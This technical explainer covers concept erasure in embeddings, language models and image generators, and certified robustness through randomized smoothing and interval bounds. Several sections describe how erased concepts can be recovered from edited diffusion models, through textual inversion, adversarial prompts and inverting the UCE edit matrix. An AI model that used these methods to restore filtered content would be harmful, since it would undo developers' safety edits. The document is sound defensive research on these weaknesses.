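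The same averaging can make a defence look effective even when it makes the sensitive attribute easier to detect. An earlier proposal for medical embeddings fits a regression on the sensitive attribute and subtracts its prediction from each patient's embedding. In the hospital's case, the average patient with a tube differs from the average patient without one mainly in having a collapsed lung. Subtracting that difference makes treated patients' collapsed lungs look healthier but leaves untreated ones looking the same, so the two become easier to tell apart. The neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 on raw embeddings to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text.

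### Erasing within each diagnosis

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) equalises the averages of patients with and without a tube separately among those who have a collapsed lung and those who do not. It applies LEACE to a concept with two components, one for each diagnosis, each recording how far a patient's tube status departs from the average for that diagnosis. It is still a single formula, and it removes at most two directions. The hospital needs tube and diagnosis labels to fit the formula, but can then apply it to a new patient without knowing the diagnosis.

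TC-LEACE deliberately gives up guardedness over the whole population. It keeps the part of the association between tubes and the embedding that arises through the diagnosis, because recipients are entitled to know the diagnosis. An audit of the whole population alone would therefore rate TC-LEACE as the leakier method, at 0.857 against 0.804, even though the conditional figures are practically the same.

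TC-LEACE is more useful to the hospital because it cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. It did not improve protection against the stronger attacker, because it is also a linear method and a neural network gets around it just as easily.

On CelebA, the case for TC-LEACE is weaker. He et al. predicted in advance that it would reduce the part of the linear task loss that comes from comparing images that differ in the erased attribute. Across all 85 task-attribute pairs, this part fell for all four models, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.039, but the prediction failed its test because correcting for twelve tests raised them to between 0.056 and 0.109. In the third of pairs with the strongest association between task and attribute, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss. In the third with the weakest association, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it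 can remove two directions where LEACE removes one.

Conditional leakage was no weaker on CelebA. After LEACE, the conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, and at least 91 per cent of the leakage in the raw embeddings remained. But the average difference between the population and conditional figures was only about 0.003. Where task and attribute are nearly unrelated, an ordinary audit with a neural network would have detected the leakage. The risk of a misleading audit arises mainly when the association is strong, and the realistic evidence for that case comes from one pair of labels at one hospital. Each test group there contained just 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and the researchers had explored the dataset before finalizing their plan.

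### Patients outside the fitting data

Linear guardedness is only approximate for patients outside the fitting records, because LEACE relies on estimates made from those records. With d entries, n fitting records and a share p of patients with a tube, the squared distance left between the class means is roughly (d − 1)/(np(1−p)).

The hospital can only estimate the difference between the two averages, and its estimate equals the true difference plus noise. LEACE removes the direction of the estimate. In the wider population, the part of the true difference that does not lie along that direction survives, and it is as large as the noise in the remaining d − 1 directions. Each of these directions contributes 1/(np(1−p)) to the squared distance between the averages in whitened units. The strength of the original signal does not affect this distance, as long as the signal was large compared with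 the noise.

Doubling the number of records therefore halves the squared distance, and an embedding with 3,072 entries needs about four times as many records as one with 768. The formula assumes that new patients come from the same population as the old ones. A change of scanner or treatment policy would add an error that the formula does not include.

The CelebA results agree with this reasoning. Each eraser used roughly 93,000 images and 768 entries. For an attribute that a fifth of the images share, the formula gives the best possible linear attack an AUROC of about 0.56. The linear attacks that He and colleagues ran averaged 0.538 to 0.554.

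For the chest X-rays, they also separated the effect of sampling error from that of the conflict between global and within-diagnosis erasure. They refitted each eraser on data that included the test embeddings it would release, then reran the logistic regression attack with the diagnosis known.

| Eraser and fitting data | AUROC, no collapsed lung | AUROC, collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, other patients | 0.608 | 0.604 |
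| LEACE, the released embeddings | 0.564 | 0.530 |
| TC-LEACE, other patients | 0.651 | 0.594 |
| TC-LEACE, the released embeddings | 0.502 | 0.483 |

Once sampling error was removed, TC-LEACE left this attacker at chance. The attacker still did better than chance after LEACE, which is mathematically unavoidable while the linear task signal remains. The figure of 0.651 was high because TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 tube patients without a collapsed lung. The researchers added this analysis after the main experiment, so it is exploratory, but it suggests a precaution. A hospital that makes a single release and knows the tube status of everyone in it can fit the eraser on exactly those records, though it cannot do this for next year's patients.

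### Does nonlinear erasure solve this?

A nonlinear eraser might not remove everything that neural networks can still read in the hospital's embeddings after linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, nobody can feasibly edit embeddings to stop every nonlinear reader while keeping the rest of the information. They argue that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it, and that in the worst case an embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form.

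This is a conjecture about the worst case and has not been proved. An attacker without the key could not read an encrypted attribute either, so the argument applies more to removing all information than to stopping a recipient with an ordinary neural network. There is also no obvious reason for a vision model's embeddings to resemble encrypted data. Still, the argument explains why a nonlinear counterpart to LEACE, with a short formula and no assumptions about the data, is unlikely to appear.

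Early attempts used kernels, which implicitly convert an embedding into a long list of nonlinear features, and then erased the concept linearly from that list. For the four points, adding x₁x₂ as a feature and erasing it would work. But Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against linear readers of those features. An attacker can apply a further nonlinear step, and erasers built with one kernel have tended to fail against readers that use another.

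*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) proves that, after perfect erasure, an embedding can carry at most as much information about the original as remains uncertain once the attribute is known. Suppose a dataset contains only four embeddings, all equally common: female nurse, female surgeon, male nurse and male surgeon. Each carries two bits of information. Gender accounts for one of those bits, so at most one can survive. An eraser that maps both nurses to one output and both surgeons to another reaches that limit.

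An eraser that gives the female nurse and the male surgeon one output, and the male nurse and the female surgeon another, also preserves one bit of information. Its output is independent of gender, but on its own it tells a recipient nothing about profession. Anyone who already knows a person's profession can use the output to work out their gender. The theorem measures how much information survives but doesn't measure whether a recipient can use it.

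The paper's method reaches the limit only if the groups' distributions match after relabelling, as they do here. Otherwise it has to assign some outputs at random, which keeps the erasure perfect but loses information. It also assumes that only finitely many embeddings can occur and that none occurs in more than one group. That suits a fixed vocabulary of English words better than X-rays, since a new X-ray will almost never produce an embedding seen before. For real data, the researchers estimate the distributions from samples. In their tests on text embeddings, the method leaked much less than earlier ones, but the proof does not cover estimation errors, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* notes that small datasets may not support good estimates.

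Newer methods train a neural network to do the erasing. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of dependence that is above zero whenever some smooth function of the embedding varies with some smooth function of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, the measure is zero exactly when the embedding and the attribute are independent. Akbari and colleagues describe the result as guarding against nonlinear adversaries, but that holds only if the measure is zero in the whole population. They minimise an estimate from a sample, using a non-convex search that may stop short of the minimum. They also have to assume that any dependence is smooth enough to detect from a sample, which would not be true if the embedding contained the attribute in encrypted form.

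*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* trains an encoder to turn each embedding into a code that is independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the embedding from the code and the attribute together. Its theorem establishes perfect nonlinear guardedness if the rebuilding is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute in the whole population. But that independence is part of the definition of perfect nonlinear guardedness, so the protection is a premise of the theorem. The theorem adds that such a code keeps as much other information as possible. The paper states that training may not reach either condition.

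The theorem also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. Chest tubes and collapsed lungs, for example, are not independent of each other. In a simulation that violated this assumption to increasing degrees, the attribute stayed hidden, but the information entangled with it was gradually lost.

The measured results are good. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, the method held gender classifiers to about 56 per cent accuracy, which the paper treats as roughly chance, while a profession classifier reached about 74 per cent. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator managed about 61 per cent on professions, even with profession labels to help it. The research group d_model, in a post on erasers that AI agents invented, also reports beating LEACE against nonlinear classifiers with edits just as small. Pont and Garth found that separating the unwanted concept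 from the task before erasure raised accuracy on the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, at similar leakage. These results cover only the attacks that researchers tested. They make a nonlinear eraser a sensible choice against a neural network, but the hospital could not use them to offer patients the kind of guarantee that LEACE gives against linear predictors.

Even after perfect nonlinear erasure, someone who knows the correct label for the permitted task can sometimes infer the erased concept. Suppose half the women in a dataset are nurses, a tenth of the men are, and everyone else is a surgeon. An eraser could make its output independent of gender by leaving the men's labels unchanged and relabelling four fifths of the female nurses as surgeons. The output would then be "nurse" for 10 per cent of each gender, so nobody could infer gender from the output alone. But a colleague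 who knows that someone is a nurse and sees the output "surgeon" can infer that the person is a woman.

He and colleagues prove that when task and attribute are associated, an embedding that is fully independent of the attribute and still informative about the task must reveal something about the attribute to a person who knows the task label. A nonlinear eraser for the hospital would have to work within each diagnosis, and they do not supply one. They recommend that custodians who have to worry about nonlinear attackers either develop such a method or rely on controls outside the embeddings, such as restricted access and data-use agreements.

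## Does an optimal edit remove the concept from the model?

LEACE edits one set of vectors, and its theorem concerns linear predictors applied to those vectors. This suited the hospital, which released only the vectors. But engineers who erase a concept inside a model usually want the model to stop using the concept, or to be unable to produce it. The theorem does not cover the later layers, many of them nonlinear, that process the edited vectors before the model gives an output.

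### Erasing a concept at every layer of a language model

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which its layers update one after another. If an engineer erases a concept after one layer, a later layer can compute it again from the nonlinear traces that remain. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which applies an eraser at every layer.

The engineer has to fit these erasers in order because each one changes the vectors that the next layer receives. Concept scrubbing fits the first eraser, applies it, passes the edited vectors to the next layer, and fits the next eraser there. If the engineer instead fitted all the erasers from a single run of the unedited model and then switched them on together, the second eraser would rely on means and covariances that no longer applied, and the class averages could differ again.

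Belrose and colleagues used this method to test how much language models rely on parts of speech. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens of automatically tagged text and tested the models on about 4.2 million more. They measured the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions as the concept occupied. The results below are for four of the seven models they tested, from Meta's LLaMA family and EleutherAI's Pythia family.

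| Bits per byte | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Random erasure did almost no harm, so the models evidently rely on something in the directions that carry part of speech. It is harder to say how much they rely on it, because SAL, which also achieves linear guardedness, raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, compared with 1.04 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL damages other useful features, and that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the models' reliance on part of speech.

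LEACE may cause some of the same damage. After LEACE scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies, which ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information should not by itself make a model that bad. Some of the damage probably arose because the layers received vectors unlike any in training.

The opposite error is also possible, because a network can keep using nonlinear traces of the concept. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) tries to control for both errors in a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. It compares each erasure with 999 matched control erasers, and counts an erasure as complete only if a linear classifier scores at most 0.02 above chance on held-out data. Where nonlinear layers follow the edit, it treats the loss of accuracy as a lower bound on the network's reliance on the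 concept. The controls help rule out damage that any comparable edit would do, but an eraser can also damage other features that share directions with the concept.

The choice of eraser can change which layers of a network appear to use a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. Linear classifiers read part of speech best from earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to read need not be where the network depends on it.

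Part of speech is a very broad concept. Belrose and colleagues write that researchers still need to scrub much narrower concepts and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. They also suggest scrubbing during training, but do not know whether the network would then encode the concept in a nonlinear form that the eraser misses.

### Training on erased data

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, studied how well a network learns to classify images after an eraser has removed the simplest differences between the classes. Earlier work suggested that networks first learn from averages and covariances and only later from subtler patterns. If so, erasing the simple differences should slow learning.

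LEACE gives every class the same mean. For this study, Nora Belrose derived QLEACE (quadratic LEACE), which also gives every class the same covariance matrix. After this edit, no quadratic predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. A quadratic predictor can use the entries, their squares and their products, so this guarantee applies to the reader who found the chest tubes by multiplying two entries.

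QLEACE has to apply a different formula to each class, and the edited values can reveal which formula was used. Suppose a pixel's value lies between −6 and 6 and averages zero in two equally common classes, with a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. LEACE changes nothing because the means already match. QLEACE brings both standard deviations to 2 by doubling the values in class A and multiplying those in class B by two thirds. The means and variances now match, but every value in class B lies between −4 and 4, so any value outside that range must belong to class A.

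Quirke and Belrose trained networks on three sets of labelled images: CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and Street View House Numbers. They measured difficulty by plotting the loss on validation data against the number of training images and taking the area under the curve, so a larger figure means slower learning. These are their results for CIFAR-10 with normalised pixels:

| Network | Original images | LEACE | QLEACE |
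|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple network) | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (an early image network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 (a modern image network) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a modern image network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

LEACE slowed learning across the datasets and network types, and widening the networks beyond about a thousand neurons did not overcome the effect. For ConvNeXt V2, though, the rise in the table is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.15. After LEACE, the networks still learned to tell the classes apart, only more slowly.

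QLEACE slowed the simpler networks further on CIFAR-10, but it made the task much easier for ConvNeXt V2. In both modern networks, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then dropped sharply and ended lower than on the original images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and attribute it to label information that QLEACE added. Backfiring also occurred in small perceptrons on CIFARNet.

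The QLEACE theorem covers every predictor that the LEACE theorem covers and many more, but QLEACE sometimes gave worse protection than LEACE against networks that neither theorem covers. A variant that applies the same edit to every image cannot add label information, but it leaves some quadratic information in place. On some networks, this variant slowed learning less than LEACE did. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic methods they tried.

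### Rewriting how an image generator reads a prompt

Developers want to stop image generators from imitating living artists or producing nudity. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. Inside the image network, cross-attention layers multiply these embeddings by weight matrices to determine which parts of the image each word affects, and how.

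Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only those matrices. The developer lists embeddings cᵢ to erase, a replacement cᵢ* for each, and embeddings cⱼ to preserve. To erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan, for example, the replacement could be the embedding of "art". If W₀ is an original matrix, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) chooses the new matrix W that minimises

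$$\sum_{i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^{*}\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2$$

An explicit formula gives the optimal edit in under a minute, without any training. The formula inverts a matrix built from the listed embeddings, but this matrix has no inverse if the list has fewer concepts than an embedding has entries. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an extra term in the objective that guarantees that the inverse exists.

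The result guarantees that no other matrix has a smaller total error on the listed embeddings. LEACE treats erasure as a constraint, whereas UCE treats it as one part of a sum, so the matrix that minimizes the sum may erase less completely if that reduces the other part enough.

A small example shows the trade. Let the embedding of "church" be (1, 0), and suppose we want to replace it with (0, 0) while preserving "tower" at (1, 1) and "tree" at (0, 1). For simplicity, let W₀ leave vectors unchanged. The best matrix gives

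$$(1,0)\to(\tfrac13,0),\qquad (1,1)\to(\tfrac23,1),\qquad (0,1)\to(\tfrac13,1)$$

The optimal edit removes only two thirds of "church" and shifts the other two by a third each. Its total error is ⅓, compared with 1 for no edit. Anyone who can feed the model an embedding directly can enter (3, 0) and recover the original output for "church" exactly.

This weakness extends beyond the example. Because each target W₀cᵢ* is an output of the old matrix, the UCE formula always has the form W = W₀M, where M depends only on the listed embeddings and is the same in every edited layer. The edit is therefore equivalent to multiplying the text embeddings by M and leaving the old matrices in place. If M has an inverse, an attacker can apply that inverse to an embedding and undo the edit in all layers at once. The edit leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including the parts that generate the visual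 features of a church.

### Damage to other concepts

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the trade-off for a single erased concept. If a preserved concept's embedding overlaps with the erased concept's embedding, by a measure that accounts for all the listed embeddings, the edit must change the preserved concept's output by at least a fixed fraction of the change in the erased concept's output. In the example, that fraction is one half for "tower".

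They tested UCE on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, using an image classifier to count how often the requested object appeared. On average, erasing an object reduced how often it appeared from 85.9 to 7.8 per cent and lowered the rate for the other nine by 6.7 percentage points. Results varied widely between objects. Erasing cassette players lowered the rate for the others by 20.8 points, and golf balls still appeared in 56 per cent of images after they were erased.

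Gandikota and colleagues had reported better results on the same ten objects: an average of 2.6 per cent for the erased object, 0.8 per cent for golf balls, and no average loss for the others. The set-ups differ, however. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, count a "tape player" as a cassette player, whereas earlier tests would have scored it as a successful erasure. Gandikota and colleagues also found that erasing 100 artists hardly affected general image quality but erasing 500 ruined it, and that an edit against nudity reduced flagged images by only 49 per cent on a benchmark of inappropriate prompts.

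Part of the damage may come from the choice of replacement. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that a fixed neutral replacement ignores the effect on other concepts, so they choose a replacement for each concept separately. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, this method lowered the score for the other objects by 5.6 points, slightly less than UCE did, but left slightly more of the erased object (9.6 per cent).

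Zhang and colleagues' own method requires that the edit leave the output for every listed embedding unchanged. In the church example this would rule out every edit, because "tower" and "tree" together span the whole plane. When the list is long, the method can protect only the list's main directions, so it limits the change in the listed outputs rather than preventing it. The method reduced the erased object's average rate to 0.8 per cent and the loss for other objects to 2.4 points.

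A loss of 2.4 points is still more than one would expect from a theorem of exact preservation. Zhang and colleagues explain that the theorem covers the embedding of a concept, but Stable Diffusion adds a second vector that encodes the word's position in the prompt, and its text encoder then mixes information between words. The matrices therefore never receive exactly the vectors in the theorem. In FLUX, a newer generator, the researchers edited an earlier layer to avoid the problem, and the loss fell to 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE. The paper's discussion gives the UCE loss as 23.9, but in the paper's results 23.9 measures how often the erased objects still appeared.

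### Bringing an erased concept back

Asking an edited model for the erased concept by name tests only the route the edit changed. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, tried several others on ten objects and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used textual inversion, which searches for an input embedding that makes the model draw the concept, and another attack that searches for an adversarial prompt. They also added extra noise during generation and had edited models finish images the unedited model had begun.

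The table compares UCE with gradient ascent, which retrains the model to make images of the concept less likely. Each figure is the percentage of images in which a classifier detected the concept.

| Test | UCE | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the erased concept | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Textual inversion | 71.2 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8 | 6.5 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 2.7 |
| Finishing an image after 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 1.1 |
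| Finishing an image after 10 of 50 steps | 62.1 | 3.2 |
| Prompt names an unrelated concept | 75.0 | 52.2 |

The unedited model scored 78.0 per cent on the finishing test, so after ten steps UCE had lost most of its effect. This is a diagnostic test more than a realistic attack, since anyone who has the original model can use it instead. Textual inversion, however, is a practical threat wherever developers publish the weights. Its search alone is not enough to bring the concept back, since it failed on the model edited with gradient ascent. That comparison is imperfect, though, because gradient ascent also made the model much worse at drawing unrelated things.

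A model that passed one test could fail another. After editing with STEREO, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, the model never produced the concept when a prompt named it, and did so in only 6.3 per cent of images under textual inversion. But when the original model ran the first ten steps of generation and the edited model finished the image, the concept appeared in 21.2 per cent of images. After more than 100,000 generations, Lu and colleagues concluded that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept without destroying its ability to produce it.

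### When steering is the optimal edit

To steer a model away from a concept, engineers usually take the difference s between its average activation (internal vector) with the concept and the average without it, scale s to length one, and subtract from each activation h its component along s:

$$f(h)=h-\langle h,s\rangle s$$

*MidSteer* equates this edit with LEACE, and so with the smallest edit, when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. The proof also requires s to have length one, although the paper describes that scaling as optional. If the class means were (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and s were their unscaled difference (2, 0), the formula would turn the first entry x₁ into −3x₁, tripling the gap between the means instead of closing it.

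The conditions on mean and covariance affect only the size of the edit. Even when they fail, subtracting the component along s makes the class averages equal, so linear guardedness still holds. In the earlier example with two correlated entries, this steering projection had a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. If we add 3 to the first entry of every vector, the change from the steering projection rises to 11 because the projection now also removes the shared average, while the change from LEACE stays at 1.5.

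*MidSteer* measures a similar side effect in SDXL, another image generator, when switching "horse" to "motorcycle". Switching subtracts twice the component along s, and the optimal version again corrects for the mean and covariance. Plain steering altered images of cows, pigs and dogs more than the corrected edit did. For cows, the FID, a standard measure of distance from the original images, was 42.7 with plain steering and 25.2 with the correction. For legislators, plain steering altered the images slightly less, with an FID of 24.6 compared with 28.2 for the corrected edit.

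An engineer can check whether the activations satisfy the condition before calling a steering edit optimal. *MidSteer* reports that estimating the covariance from 50,000 samples took under 30 minutes for the 14-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. A developer has to do this only once per model.

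## What does a robustness certificate prove?

A robustness certificate covers a model's prediction on one input and proves that there are no adversarial examples within the certified radius. Concept erasure instead gives a guarantee about averages over many records.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives two well-known adversarial examples. Noise too faint to see can make a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, and a few stickers can make a network misread a stop sign that a driver would still recognise.

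### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier from any existing classifier, called the base classifier. Given an X-ray, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier picks most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. The noise shifts each pixel value by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ.

An exact answer would take infinitely many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate it from a sample, in four steps:

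1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on p_A, the share of votes the candidate would get from infinitely many copies. The bound comes from a standard statistical method that overshoots the true share at most 0.1 per cent of the time.
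4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the candidate and a certified radius.

The theorem behind the radius holds for any base classifier, but one that was not trained on noisy images will usually classify them inconsistently, which leads to a small radius or none. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. Many later systems use a diffusion model to remove most of the noise before classifying the image. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier.

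### Why the radius holds

If p_B is the share of votes for the runner-up, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, because a standard normal variable falls below 1 about 84 per cent of the time.

Suppose an attacker shifts the image by a vector δ. The noisy copies now scatter around a new centre, and the base classifier gives a different answer for some of them. We know only that it returned the candidate class for a share p_A of the copies around the old centre, so we have to consider the worst case among all base classifiers consistent with that share.

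That classifier gives the candidate's label to the points that the shift makes rarest, which are those lying away from the direction of δ. Its boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to δ. To win a share p_A around the old centre, it must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from it. The shift brings the centre closer to the boundary by the length of δ, so the candidate's share falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

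No other base classifier with the same p_A can lose more. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two shares become equal when the length of δ reaches R, so the candidate still wins for any shorter shift.

The four-step procedure sets p_B = 1 − p_A instead of estimating p_B separately. This assumes that every vote the candidate didn't get went to a single rival, and it shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

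### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call their guarantee tight because, for every shift longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at the original image but a smoothed answer that changes after the shift. With more information about the classifier than its vote shares, it is sometimes possible to certify a larger radius.

Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, with σ = 1, and the base classifier answers B between 1 and 2 and A everywhere else. About 13.6 per cent of noisy copies land between 1 and 2, so p_A is 0.864 and the certified radius is 1.10. But B gets at most about 38 per cent of the vote at any input, so the smoothed classifier always answers A and its true radius is infinite. The certificate stops at 1.10 because a different classifier, one that answers B everywhere above 1.10, would have produced the same votes at 0.

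The gap can be extreme in high dimensions. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) compares the usual certificate, for noise drawn uniformly from a ball, with a perfect one that uses complete information about the classifier. For some cone-shaped boundaries, the usual certificate becomes worthless as the dimension grows, even though the smoothed classifier's confidence stays close to 100%. The paper also tests three real image classifiers on CIFAR-10. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, slightly wider noise raised the vote for the predicted class, and the paper proves that the usual certificate is too small wherever this happens. Querying the classifier with several kinds of noise can close the gap, but the number of kinds the proof needs generally grows exponentially with the dimension.

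The formula has been tight since 2019, but researchers have still raised certified accuracy a great deal by improving the classifiers they apply it to.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospital smooths its pneumothorax classifier with σ = 0.5, taking the full brightness range as 1, and all 100,000 noisy copies of an X-ray get the same label. This doesn't prove that p_A is 1, since a rare dissenting vote may simply not have turned up. If the true share were p, the chance of 100,000 agreeing votes would be p multiplied by itself 100,000 times. Setting that chance to the permitted failure probability of 0.001 gives the lower bound:

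$$p_A \ge 0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx 0.99993,\qquad R\approx 0.5\times 3.81\approx 1.91$$

A 224 by 224 colour image, a common input format, has 150,528 values. A change of length 1.91 spread evenly over them alters each by 1.91/√150,528, or about 0.0049, which is about 1.25 grey levels out of 255. An attacker could instead concentrate the change and move three values from one end of the range to the other. The noise used to certify this radius is far larger, with a typical length of about 194.

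A million unanimous votes would raise the radius only to 2.17. If 1 per cent of the original 100,000 votes went to another class, the radius would fall to about 1.1. To certify much larger radii, the hospital would need a larger σ, which makes the images harder to classify.

### How often a certificate can be wrong

A failure probability of 0.001 per input allows up to 1,000 expected false certificates in a million queries. The real number may be much lower. With these settings, the lower bound on p_A can never exceed 0.99993, so it can't be too high for an input whose true p_A is above that. And even when the bound is too high, the smoothed classifier may still be robust at the stated radius, because the formula allows for the worst possible base classifier.

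A hospital that finds 1,000 false certificates too many can choose a smaller failure probability, which reduces the certified radius only slightly. In the worked example, lowering that probability to one in a billion reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.77 and the expected number of false certificates in a million queries to at most 0.001.

The 99.9 per cent confidence applies to the procedure before the noise is drawn. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that a confidence interval gives no guarantee about an individual estimate afterwards. An operator who dislikes a result also can't draw more samples and test again, because the first test has already used up the allowed 0.1 per cent chance of error. Someone who runs the procedure ten times and keeps the largest radius may be wrong up to 1 per cent of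 the time. Voráček proposes using a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold together with the stated probability, so that the operator can stop early on easy inputs and keep sampling on hard ones.

### What the smoothing certificate assumes

Besides covering only ℓ2 changes and assuming exact arithmetic, the certificate depends on how the operator runs the vote.

The noisy copies have to be independent. If a programmer saved time by generating 1,000 noise patterns and using each one 100 times, the software would count 100,000 votes, but only 1,000 of them would be independent. With σ = 0.5 and unanimous votes, it would report a radius of 1.91, when 1,000 independent votes support only 1.23.

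The hospital has to use the smoothed classifier, because the certificate doesn't apply to the base classifier, which takes much less computation at one run per image. Finding the smoothed classifier's exact answer would require a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a separate prediction procedure, which returns the smoothed classifier's answer or abstains, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of returning anything else. With 100 copies per image, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and abstained 12 per cent of the time. Certifying an image took 110 seconds. An attacker can exploit the abstentions by choosing a change just inside the true radius that leaves the top two classes almost tied. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, but the prediction procedure often abstains.

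The model must also stay fixed. If the hospital retrains the base classifier, the old vote shares no longer describe it, and the hospital has to certify each input again. The noise level must also stay the same throughout the certified ball. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses less noise on some images than on others by choosing the level with a second smoothed classifier and certifying that choice as well. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two failure probabilities are added together.

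Finally, the vote has to include every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding copies on which the base classifier is unsure can break the theorem. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90 per cent of the rest vote for one class, only 9 per cent of all copies were both kept and given that label. The proof limits how fast the 9 per cent can change, but not the 90 per cent, because moving the input can also change how many copies the system discards.

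Their simplest counterexample has a single number as input and σ = 1. The system labels noisy copies below −1 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. At an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6 per cent of the remaining votes, which gives a radius of 0.19 in the formula. But the vote is symmetric around zero, so the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

Khilji and colleagues then examined the published image code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that uses such a filter. Its calculation certified 60.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images as correctly classified at radius 0.5. A valid calculation from the same noisy copies certified only 32.0 per cent, less than the 39.2 per cent certified with no filter. Among 128 images chosen without looking at the model's output, the team found 12 whose label changed inside the claimed radius. An operator can keep the filter and repair the certificate by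 counting the discarded copies in the total.

### Certificates without sampling

Other methods calculate a guarantee from the network's weights, with no noise and no failure probability. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each input can take and works out, layer by layer, the range each neuron can take.

Consider a network with inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2 and two neurons that replace negative results with zero:

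$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad s=h_1-h_2$$

The network outputs "pneumothorax" if the score s is positive. Here h₁ = 0.8 and h₂ = 0.4, so s = 0.4. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.05, h₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The score is then at least 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which proves that these changes can't alter the output.

If the attacker can change each input by 0.1, h₁ can be as low as 0.6 and h₂ as high as 0.6, so the method can only show that the score s is at least zero, which is not enough to certify the answer. But the answer is safe for any change below 0.2, because s stays positive as long as x₂ does. The method fails to certify it because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single input produces both.

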